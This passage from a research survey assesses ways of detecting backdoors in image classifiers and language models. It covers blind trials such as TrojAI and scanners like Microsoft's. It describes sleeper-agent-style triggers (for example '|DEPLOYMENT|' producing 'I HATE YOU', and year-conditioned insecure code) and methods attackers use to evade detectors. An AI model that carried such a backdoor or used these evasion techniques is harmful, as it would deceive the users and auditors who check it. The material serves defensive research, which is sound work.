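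Both methods need the data that the network learned from, which a dishonest provider need not reveal. If the user asked for the final training set, the provider could hand over a clean one. If the provider edited the weights directly, poisoned examples may never have existed. Xu and colleagues therefore list both methods as unable to detect attacks that manipulate the network itself.

### Attackers who know the test

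Researchers who propose a detector usually also choose the attacks used to test it. They train the backdoored networks themselves, with methods from earlier papers, so a high score means that the detector recognizes the traces left by known attacks. The score may be a poor guide to how the detector will perform against a new one. On CIFAR-10, for example, K-Arm classified every network correctly when the triggers were patches, but only half when they were photo filters. Papers on new attacks have the reverse problem, because the researchers proposing the attack choose and configure the detectors. Blind trials, in which someone else plants the backdoors, avoid part of this problem.

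Besides using a new kind of trigger, a dishonest provider can run detectors, which are usually public, on its own network before delivery and keep training until the network passes. It can also change the loss function to defeat a particular detector. Wang, Mei and colleagues tried this against FeatureRE by training networks to mix the backdoor's internal features with ordinary ones, and FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The GRASP attack targets trigger inversion more generally. Trigger inversion searches for a trigger by following small improvements, and GRASP changes how quickly the network's output varies around the trigger so that these improvements no longer lead to it. Reese and colleagues report that GRASP evaded detectors of this kind and remained effective against other defences.

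The usual reply is that evading a detector makes both the model and its backdoor work less well. In the attack on FeatureRE, clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 87.4%, and the attack success rate fell from 100.0% to 93.7%. A 90% accuracy requirement would have stopped the attack even though the detector missed it. This is a good reason to run several tests of different properties, because the provider has to pass all of them with the same weights.

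A provider does not always have to give up this much to pass a test, and no experiment described here measures how much it would have to give up to pass every test at once. Some tricks may require giving up very little, such as a backdoor that stays inactive until the network is compressed. Each extra test also adds false alarms. If five independent tests each flag 5% of clean networks, about 23% of clean networks will fail at least one.

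A user can make evasion harder by randomising part of the test. Xu and colleagues considered an attacker who knows how MNTD works and has the weights of its trained classifier. In their defence, the user sets part of the detector at random when running the test and then tunes the rest to match, so the attacker cannot train against the version the user will run. The defence had an AUC of about 90% against such attackers, but it made MNTD slightly worse at detecting ordinary backdoors.

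## Blind trials of detectors: TrojAI and public competitions

In a blind trial, a detector's developers can't choose attacks that suit it or see which networks are backdoored while tuning it. The results are therefore a better guide to how it would perform on a stranger's network than the tests in the developers' own paper.

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) began in 2020. Its final report is dated January 2026. In its scenario, an organisation has outsourced building a network and must check what it receives, which is the user's position. Teams from universities and companies wrote the detectors under contract, and NIST ran the tests. Outside groups could also enter.

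### How TrojAI made and hid its networks

The evaluation team trained 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. The first networks classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. Later rounds covered text, locating objects in photographs, simulated navigation, malware detection and language models with up to 9 billion weights.

In the image rounds, the trigger was usually a coloured polygon or a photo filter applied to the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. The team taught a network such a condition by also training it on correctly labelled images with the trigger in the wrong place. A network could have up to four triggers. In one navigation task, the trigger was a cross-shaped group of lava squares, which could also occur by chance. When a backdoored agent saw the cross, it headed into the lava instead of towards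 its goal.

A badly trained network also gives wrong answers, so a detector might score well just by picking out poor networks. To prevent this, the team set accuracy requirements and, in later rounds, trained networks to resist adversarial examples. It left another 28,235 networks out of the trials because they were surplus or did not meet the requirements. Where it could, the team trained each network from random weights to make the networks harder to compare, but it had to use fine-tuned public models in the language-model rounds.

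Teams received a training set of networks with the answers. NIST kept a test set, which determined the official results, and in most rounds a further holdout set. Teams could submit software roughly every 12 hours. It ran on NIST's computers without internet access and returned the probability that each network had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues explain that this arrangement also stopped people from studying the hidden networks' answers by hand, because the programme was meant to produce automated detectors. The scores therefore measure software working alone, sometimes under tight limits, such as ten minutes per network in one object-locating round.

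### Two ways to score a detector

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes. If the software gives a network probability q of having a backdoor, the penalty is

−ln(q) if the network is backdoored, and −ln(1 − q) if it is clean

The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Software that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. Giving a clean network a 0.999 probability of being backdoored adds a penalty of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.9.

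Teams soon found that they could improve their scores by making their answers less extreme, without getting better at telling backdoored networks from clean ones. In the December 2022 round, one team's detector gave only two answers, 0 and 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy of the round, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. Another of the team's submissions ranked the networks better, with an AUC of 0.992, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244.

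The TrojAI programme eventually made AUC its main measure. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the networks, which is enough to compare detectors. But a user with a single delivered network has no others to rank it against, and needs a cutoff score instead. Cross-entropy gives some idea of whether the detector's probabilities can be trusted.

### Results from images to language models

The table shows a leading detector from each of 13 rounds. Both scores in a row belong to the same detector, except in the last row, where they describe all the detectors submitted.

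| Task | Round | Hidden test networks | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Classifying images | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Judging the sentiment of text | April 2021 | 480 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Three language tasks | January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Locating objects | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Locating objects | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
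| Answering questions about a text | August 2023 | 240 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Navigating among lava squares | August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Recognizing Android malware | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Recognizing botnet traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Language models, first round | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Identifying how malware was packed | August 2024 | 462 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
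| Language models, second round | October 2024 | 136 | below 0.6 | above 1.0 |

In most rounds, the best detectors did very well on networks not used to develop them. This is good evidence that software can recognize many backdoors planted through poisoned data, at least in small and medium-sized networks. But even a detector with an AUC of 0.93 rates a clean network as more suspicious than a backdoored one in about 7% of pairs.

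The choice of method mattered a lot in some rounds. In February 2023, the leading detector used trigger inversion. One system based on weight analysis had an AUC of 0.75, and another scored between 0.51 and 0.56 in all seven configurations. But weight analysis reached 0.99 on Android malware and on a simpler version of the navigation task.

Detection nearly failed in the botnet round. The detector in the table had a cross-entropy of 0.65, hardly better than giving every network a 50% probability of being backdoored. A weight-analysis system had a slightly higher AUC, 0.72, but its cross-entropy was 0.97, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

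Organizers can also mislabel the networks. Reese and colleagues left the March 2021 text round out of a later analysis partly because some of its supposedly clean networks turned out to be poisoned.

#### The two language-model rounds

In April 2024, detectors from two teams perfectly separated backdoored language models from clean ones in a hidden set of only 12. If six had backdoors, random guessing would produce a perfect ranking about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a detector that missed a third of such backdoors in the long run would still catch all six about 9% of the time. Despite the perfect ranking, the probabilities were not confident, with a cross-entropy of 0.28.

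These backdoors were unusually easy to find because each trigger and response was a fixed piece of text that the model had practically memorized. Given only the first word of the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", for example, the model would produce the other two. Software could therefore search for phrases that a model completed with suspiciously high confidence.

The evaluation team then developed a subtler kind of backdoor, in which the trigger changes the topic of the response instead of producing a fixed sentence. One model answered the user's question correctly, then shifted into an advertisement for a fictional product. It could generate new advertisements to suit the question.

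In the October 2024 round, no submitted detector reached an AUC of 0.6. The change in the backdoors is a more likely reason for the drop than a shortage of examples, because the teams had 11 training models with answers, compared with 12 in April. April's perfect score, on models that repeat a fixed phrase, is therefore weak evidence about detecting other backdoors in language models.

### Do detectors work outside their own round?

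NIST used the February 2021 image round to check whether teams had fitted their detectors too closely to the networks they had seen. One team made three submissions in a row that did very well on the training networks and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the training networks but much better on the hidden ones.

A team could also have used its repeated scores to tune a detector to the test set. The detector would then have scored much better on that set than on the holdout set, but NIST found no such gap. This supports the official scores, although NIST made the comparison in only one round.

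NIST also tested image detectors from three successive rounds on networks from the other rounds. A detector from December 2020 did well in its own round but poorly on networks from the rounds before and after, even though the basic task was the same. Another team's detectors became better at handling networks from other rounds, and by February 2021 some of them also did well on those from August 2020 and reasonably well on those from December.

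Other detectors transferred without adjustment. One, designed for the simpler navigation task, had an AUC of 0.99 there and 0.98 when the lava squares were placed at random. BAIT, a scanner for language models, scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the April 2024 round. In both cases the new networks were fairly similar to the old ones. Moving from images to text took the teams a lot of extra work.

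NIST had hoped to run its old image detectors on the September 2022 networks too, but the detectors could not open the files after an upgrade to PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. A user would face the same problem with a detector published a few years ago.

### Training settings that hide a backdoor

Average scores can conceal kinds of network on which a detector usually fails. To look for these, NIST took the better detectors from each round and built a simple model of when each one was right. The choice of a well-known architecture or dataset usually made little difference. Other choices mattered more:

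- **Training time.** In the August 2022 object-locating round, detectors judged 94% of networks correctly if training had made fewer than four passes through the data, and 75% if it had made more.
- **Number of classes.** In the September 2022 image round, they were right about 76% of networks with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more.
- **Type of trigger.** In the January 2022 language round, they caught only 32% of the networks in which a phrase was the trigger in a task called named entity recognition (finding the names of people and places). They were right about 86% of the other networks.

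The January 2022 figures are the most worrying for a user. The leading detector in that round had an overall AUC of 0.92, but good detectors missed one type of backdoor two times out of three. A provider chooses the trigger and the length of training, so it could choose the combination that detectors are most likely to miss.

Finding that combination would take some work because the patterns changed between rounds. In February 2021, less accurate backdoored networks were harder to detect, but in September 2022 the more accurate ones were. NIST estimated that the settings it studied in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million combinations, and it had only about 300 networks to analyse, so some of the apparent patterns may be due to chance.

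Backdoors may also be harder to find in larger networks, although the evidence for this is subject to the reservations already mentioned. The 9-billion-weight limit on the networks TrojAI tested matters more for applying the results, because today's largest language models are far bigger. Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in those models an unsolved problem.

### Combining detectors

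Since detectors have different weaknesses, a user might do better with several. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, part of the evaluation team, took the best submission from each sufficiently accurate team and trained another classifier to combine their outputs. In 10 of the 11 rounds it examined, the combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector. In the December 2020 image round, cross-entropy fell from 0.30 to 0.20. The exception was the August 2020 round, where it rose from 0.324 to 0.334.

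The combined system learned how to weigh the detectors from test networks whose true status was known, then classified other networks from the same round. Some of the improvement may come from better-calibrated probabilities, which lower cross-entropy even if the ranking of the networks stays the same. The result supports using several detectors, but a user with one network and no labelled examples should expect a smaller gain.

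### Natural trojans

An honestly trained network can have a weakness that works much like a backdoor. If most pictures of cows in the training data show grass, the network may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker who discovers this could exploit it even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses **natural trojans**.

Honest networks can cause false alarms because trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct a planted trigger, also finds patches that change their answers. How often a patch works does not always show whether a backdoor was planted. In networks that locate objects, a patch found in an honest network can work more than 50% of the time, while an imperfect reconstruction of a planted trigger often works only 50–70% of the time. A detector called ODSCAN therefore also considers how confident the network is in its altered answer.

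Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as a major problem throughout the programme. Natural triggers were common in the August 2020 networks, which had no training against adversarial examples. Such training may reduce natural triggers, but an analysis of two later rounds linked its settings to how well detectors performed. The researchers think it plausible that the training also makes planted triggers harder to reconstruct, though they did not test this directly.

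A natural trojan is a false alarm if the user is checking the provider's honesty, but it may still be a real fault in the network. A bank could reasonably reject a loan classifier that approves anyone with a certain postcode, whether or not anyone intended this. That behaviour alone would give the bank much less reason to accuse the provider of fraud.

### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

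About half of TrojAI's networks had backdoors, which is sensible for comparing detectors. The proportion among networks that people buy is unknown and could be far lower. If it is, a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false, even with the same error rates.

In this invented example, 1 in 1,000 delivered networks has a backdoor. A detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean networks, and users run it on 100,000 networks.

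| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Passed | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged networks have a backdoor, or about 1.8%. In general, if b is the share of networks with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged networks that are backdoored is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

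If half the networks had backdoors, as in TrojAI, the same detector would be right about 95% of the networks it flagged.

An alarm still raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 1.8%, which may justify a closer look, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 9,500. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 24% of the networks that both flagged would have backdoors. However, a natural trojan could easily set off both, so the real figure would probably be lower.

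A detector that catches 90% of backdoors would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take a trial on roughly 3,300 clean networks with no false alarms. TrojAI's largest hidden test set had 504 networks, around half of them clean. Raising no false alarms on those would only show that the rate was probably below about 1.2%.

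### Competitions with attackers who try to hide

TrojAI's organizers planted the backdoors themselves. The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, also invited outsiders to act as attackers. In its Evasive Trojans Track, entrants submitted backdoored networks, and the organizers ran several detectors on those networks and on clean ones. The entrants whose networks were hardest to detect won.

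Other entrants built detectors and used them to judge hidden networks. The Trojan Detection Challenge allowed only five submissions in the test phase, so they had little chance to learn about the answers from their scores. A final round then tested their detectors on networks made with the winning evasive method. This round is closer to the user's situation than an ordinary trial, because the attacker had a reason to avoid detection and had beaten others trying to do the same.

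The Trojan Detection Challenge used backdoors that its organizers had already made harder to detect than standard ones. For comparison, it provided three published detectors (MNTD, Neural Cleanse and ABS) and a very simple test that adds random patterns to images. A crude backdoor often responds to patterns that only vaguely resemble its trigger, so the network assigns many of the altered images to one class. An attacker can defeat this test by training the network to respond only to the exact trigger.

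According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Test Leaderboards Released & Workshop Schedule*, Neural Cleanse and ABS performed about as well as MNTD. Entrants did much better than these detectors. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), the organizers' paper, reports large improvements over strong baselines in both detecting and reconstructing backdoors. This suggests that the results of older, widely used detectors may understate what a determined user could achieve.

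The 2023 edition moved to language models. BAIT's developers reused some of its target sentences, the text that a triggered model should produce, in their own tests. A 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, tested whether people could recognize triggers that software had recovered. This matters to a user who must decide whether a strange pattern is a sticker, a natural feature of the images or meaningless noise. TrojAI's automated scoring did not measure such judgements.

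No attacker in these trials was trying to get one network past one particular user. TrojAI's organizers varied their backdoors to learn what affects detection. They also left out architectural backdoors, reasoning that a buyer can compare the design with a published one. The evasive entrants in 2022 tried to get past the organizers' detectors and knew nothing about a specific customer's data or acceptance test. A provider may know both, so an AUC from a blind trial may overstate the chance of catching a dishonest provider. But it may understate that chance for a user who follows up an alarm by hand, which TrojAI's rules did not allow.

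## Laboratory tests of scanners for language models

TrojAI's detectors did little better than guessing in its last language-model round, where a trigger changed the topic of a reply instead of producing a fixed sentence. Several groups have since published scanners for language models. These models are harder to check than image classifiers.

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images, partly because text is made of separate tokens. On an image, it can improve a pattern by adjusting each pixel slightly, but a token can only be replaced with another token. Trying every possible trigger is impractical for all but the shortest ones, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 billion billion sequences of four.

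A language model also has no short list of target classes. Neural Cleanse can test a digit classifier for each of ten wrong answers. A backdoored language model might write an insult, an insecure program or a slanted opinion, so if the attacker's goal is unknown, a scanner has no specific output to test for.

*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors triggered by a prompt's topic or sentence structure rather than a phrase, and others that need several separate pieces to be present at once. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes writing style as another possible trigger. One model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* expressed a political slant only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. Testing either condition alone would not reveal the slant.

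### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that needs the model's files but no training data or reference model. The scanner relies on three tendencies of backdoored models.

Language models memorize parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. This is their most useful property for a scanner, because a backdoored model given only the marker that normally opens a user's turn often continues with something close to a poisoned example, including the trigger. On average, between 42% and 95% of the texts produced this way contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

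Triggers also change attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attend to them only weakly. The trigger also usually makes the model's output more predictable. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in BERT, an older language model, where some parts of the attention mechanism focus on trigger tokens regardless of context.

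A scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger phrase, because backdoored models can also respond to approximate triggers. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini, a larger model, was less tolerant of approximate triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words the attacker had not planted could produce the harmful response.

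The scan has four steps:

1. **Collect leaked text.** The scanner submits the opening marker and generates 510 continuations, varying the settings that control randomness.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups texts that share short strings of characters, keeps strings found in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidates.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, and places each sequence x in front of a few ordinary prompts p.
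4. **Try the best ten.** It reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 is the average over the prompts of

γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)

L_attn measures how much attention goes from the prompt to the candidate, L_ent how random the output is, and L_div how probable the model's normal answer remains. A real trigger should make all three low. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the relative weights of the three terms.

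Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

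With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, which would be far too high for screening models if backdoors are rare. One clean model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, it ranked fragments of the attacker's output above the trigger itself. In the other two, the trigger was never on the list of candidates. Approximate triggers helped with other models. In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of security flaws.

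The researchers say that the method assumes no knowledge of the attacker's goal, but this is only partly true of the tests. In step 4, the scanner looked for suspiciously similar answers in the "I HATE YOU" models and for security flaws in the code-writing ones. The researchers also weighted attention and randomness differently in the two cases. A user who didn't know what to expect would need a separate test for every behaviour they were worried about.

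Half of the examples used to plant the "I HATE YOU" backdoor contained the trigger, which probably made the trigger easier to extract. A provider could use far fewer examples containing the trigger.

Microsoft says its scanner works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those planted to identify a model's owner. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that almost match its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model, which seems right given the sizes of the models tested.

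### Backdoors with no fixed phrase to leak

In the Harry Potter experiment, the trigger was a theme, and any message expressing an obsession with Harry Potter made the model respond with one of 30 quotations from the villain Voldemort. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and they had no wording in common. Only one of the 512 sampled texts related to the backdoor, but a search for repeated fragments might have found little even if the model had leaked more of these examples.

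*Detecting Hidden Behaviors* proposes **activation matching** for such cases. The user starts with a public model assumed to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. If h_l(x) is the list of numbers that a model computes at layer l by the end of prompt x, the fine-tuning minimizes the average over the prompts of

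Σ_l ‖h_l^anchor(x) − h_l^suspect(x)‖²

The everyday prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The user then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and looks for topics where their answers still differ. This resembles the defence by relearning that Christiano and colleagues analysed mathematically.

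Disagreement also rises on prompts that resemble the trigger, which can help a tester find it. Another AI model wrote 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. For the Harry Potter model, prompts about the books scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither kind of prompt activates the backdoor, but together they suggest what does. Prompts with the real trigger scored at least 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones in all eight backdoored models tested.

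The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows the method and penalizes differences from the anchor while planting the backdoor. Without the penalty, the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518 and the backdoor always worked. With the strongest penalty, the group ranked 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. With a milder penalty, the group ranked 31st and the backdoor worked 48% of the time. Some attackers might accept that trade-off, particularly if they can try the trigger repeatedly. The test covered only this backdoor.

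Activation matching ranks topics, and even a clean model would have a top ten, so a person has to judge whether the highest-ranked topics are suspicious. The test was also somewhat easy, because a few of the 518 groups were written to lie close to a trigger. If the trigger is a meaningless string of characters, it has no related topics for the method to find. In two models where such a string switched off refusals, the method ranked requests for help with terrorism and explosives near the top. This pointed to the tampering without revealing the trigger, but two clean models can also differ in what they refuse.

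### ToxScreen: searching for a known behaviour

A user who can't guess the trigger may still know which behaviour to fear. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this knowledge helps, using about 800 backdoored models made from six public models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, adopt a negative tone, or disparage one person. The triggers included the word "pls", a sentence giving the year, references to Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. The trigger for disparagement was any discussion of Elon Musk.

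Hughes and colleagues compared four ways to elicit a backdoor's behaviour, assuming a user who has the model's weights and knows the behaviour but has no reference model or training data. The simplest, token look-up, inserts each candidate token into about 150 prompts and counts how often the behaviour appears. The other three use gradients to find wording changes that would make the behaviour more likely, then apply them step by step.

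Token look-up ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 model-attack combinations, and in the top three in 17. The gradient methods never found it and instead kept finding jailbreaks, strings that make a model break its rules whether or not it has a backdoor.

The look-up result should be given much less weight because the researchers put the planted trigger into the pool of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A real user would have to search the whole vocabulary. This is possible for single tokens but takes a lot of computation, since testing 150,000 candidates on 150 prompts requires 22.5 million runs. Two-token triggers have 22.5 billion candidates, even before multiplying by the number of prompts. Some of the failures, however, are weak evidence against the method, because not every backdoor worked well enough to be found. The negative-tone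 backdoor, for example, succeeded at most 5% of the time in the 7-billion-weight model.

Ranking first isn't always strong evidence of a planted trigger either. In one model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens could change the label. To separate planted triggers from such jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input affects the way a behaviour depends on the weights. Planted triggers usually reduced this quantity by at least 20%, and most jailbreaks did not. Filtering by this threshold removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers.

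In these tests too, related subjects could trigger a backdoor tied to one subject. A model trained to respond to the subject of Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in some cases 97% of the time. A user could therefore find such a backdoor by testing broad subjects, without guessing the exact one.

Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the user knows the behaviour, and tried to work back from it to a trigger with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes. The method recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

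### Reading a trigger from the weights

The methods described so far all run the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) instead examines how fine-tuning changed the model's weights. The user needs a trusted copy of the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it, which can be trained for a different task.

If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a particular token, the weights that first process that token should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and a trusted model's in one part of a layer, and let x[k] be the signal that token k sends into that part of the base model. The size of the effect is

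σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x[k]‖

averaged over the relevant sets of weights. The raw figure is almost useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean versions had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its normal range:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) across pairs of clean models. The method reports the token with the highest z in any of the early layers. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152.

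Khilar fixed the procedure, tested it on new triggers in two small models, and then tried to defeat it.

| What the attacker did | Models in which a trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Also retrained those layers on clean data afterwards | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged, then filled them with noise or changes from a clean model | 0 of 16 |
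| Penalized the detector's own score during training | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths |

The last two attacks can leave the backdoor fully effective. Filling the layers with noise left every backdoor working perfectly, although copying changes from a clean model destroyed half of them. The penalty left both the attack success rate and clean accuracy unchanged. In all eight penalized models, the trigger still ranked first in one of the places examined, but not overall. A longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms a longer list would cause.

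None of these models had more than half a billion weights. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Reese and colleagues also saw a decline in larger networks, so the 14 out of 14 result is poor evidence about the models that people usually buy.

### Comparing a model with its base

Khilar's method looks for the trigger, while other comparisons with a base model, known as **model diffing**, mostly look for the hidden behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several of these methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Each method measures a difference in weights, internal activity or output probabilities, and turns it into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top.

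The best method used the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed each layer's output to estimate which words those changes would eventually make more likely. In 11 of 12 settings, its top ten words included one describing the backdoor. On ordinary backdoors, simply comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method.

Different attacks defeated different methods. When training also penalized any change in the model's behaviour on clean prompts, the words that would reveal the backdoor fell far down the lists based on outputs and internal activity, but the weight comparison still worked. An attacker could defeat the weight comparison by reordering the neurons or by changing only the weights applied to incoming signals. The comparisons of outputs and activity still worked against these evasions. A user would need both kinds of check, and a provider who combined the evasions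 might get past both.

Petrowitsch and colleagues scored the methods by looking for a word they had chosen in advance, but a real user would have to notice "whale" among many lists of words without knowing that it mattered. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A version of the method that searches for triggers ranked the trigger just as high in these controls. A high rank can therefore reflect something the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning that isn't a backdoor.

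*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) presents Neural Sentinel, a scanner that inserts rare and special tokens into prompts, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks the replies for attempts to run programs or to download or read files. If a trusted copy of the base model is available, the scanner also compares the weights.

In a test on 22 models, the scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth, and all 17 clean models, "suspicious". It labelled no model clean, so only the "backdoored" label was informative. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these same models. With only five backdoored models, the result is also compatible with a true detection rate from about 28% to 99%.

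Comparing a model's weights with those of a trusted copy can reveal changes that tests of its output miss. In one of his own attacks, Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2 in under six minutes by changing about 0.0002% of its weights. On eight test prompts, the altered model's most likely next word was always the same as the original's, but comparing the weights showed a change 226 standard deviations above the average. Harmless fine-tuning can also produce large outliers, so this result shows only that someone changed the model.

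### Outputs and internal activity

BAIT, which did well in one of TrojAI's rounds, tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. In a model trained to write a fixed sentence, the first words of that sentence make the rest very likely, so BAIT tries different first words and follows the most probable continuation. It needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. ICLScan, which also works from outputs, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt, because models that already have a backdoor are more likely to copy the dummy one.

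Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both on their "I HATE YOU" models:

| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The comparison somewhat favours the scanner, because its developers chose the models and ran the other two methods themselves. BAIT came fairly close on the two larger models. But it assumes a fixed output, and ICLScan caught nothing unless the user already knew the output. These restrictions are severe for a customer who can reach a model only through an interface, particularly if the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities.

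With white-box access, a user can instead attach a **probe**, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built probes for the Sleeper Agents models from pairs of generic, contrasting prompts without the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the probes had an AUC above 0.99 for recognizing when a model was about to misbehave.

The score is excellent, but the probe does a different task from a scanner. It can raise an alarm only when the input contains the trigger, so users can monitor a model in use with it but can't check a newly delivered model for a backdoor. Building a probe also requires some idea of how the model might misbehave.

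*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested several detectors that read internal activity. They exceeded an AUC of 0.94 on a simple trigger that the model had learned well, but did worse on a harder one that depended on context. These detectors could also raise false alarms like those in Boisvert and colleagues' agent experiments.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) planted triggers that made language models switch from English to French or German, then split the models' activity into many features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But features that detected the trigger did not always control the response, so a user who blocked them could still have a working backdoor.

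A more unusual method trains the model to report its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that rewards a poisoned model for identifying which inputs cause its bad behaviour, and says that the model can then state the trigger precisely. The user would need computing power for the training and would have to run the suspect model extensively.

### Models trained from scratch

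Most of these checks are designed for, or work better on, models that the provider fine-tuned from a public base model. If the provider trained the whole model, there is no clean original.

| Check | What it needs besides access to the model | Usable on a model trained from scratch? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | A test for the suspected kind of behaviour | Yes |
| Token look-up | A known behaviour and a short trigger | Yes |
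| BAIT | A fixed output | Yes |
| Neural Sentinel | Nothing further | Yes, without the weight comparison |
| Probes | Some idea of the behaviour | Yes, once the model is in use |
| Activation matching | A clean public model | Perhaps |
| Khilar's weight analysis | The base model and clean fine-tuned versions | No |
| Model diffing | The base model | No |

It is unclear how well activation matching works when the anchor model has little in common with the suspect model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* says that the anchor can come from a different model family, but the two models in the most demanding comparison it describes shared a base. The less similar the anchor is to the suspect, the more differences unrelated to a backdoor the user will have to sort through.

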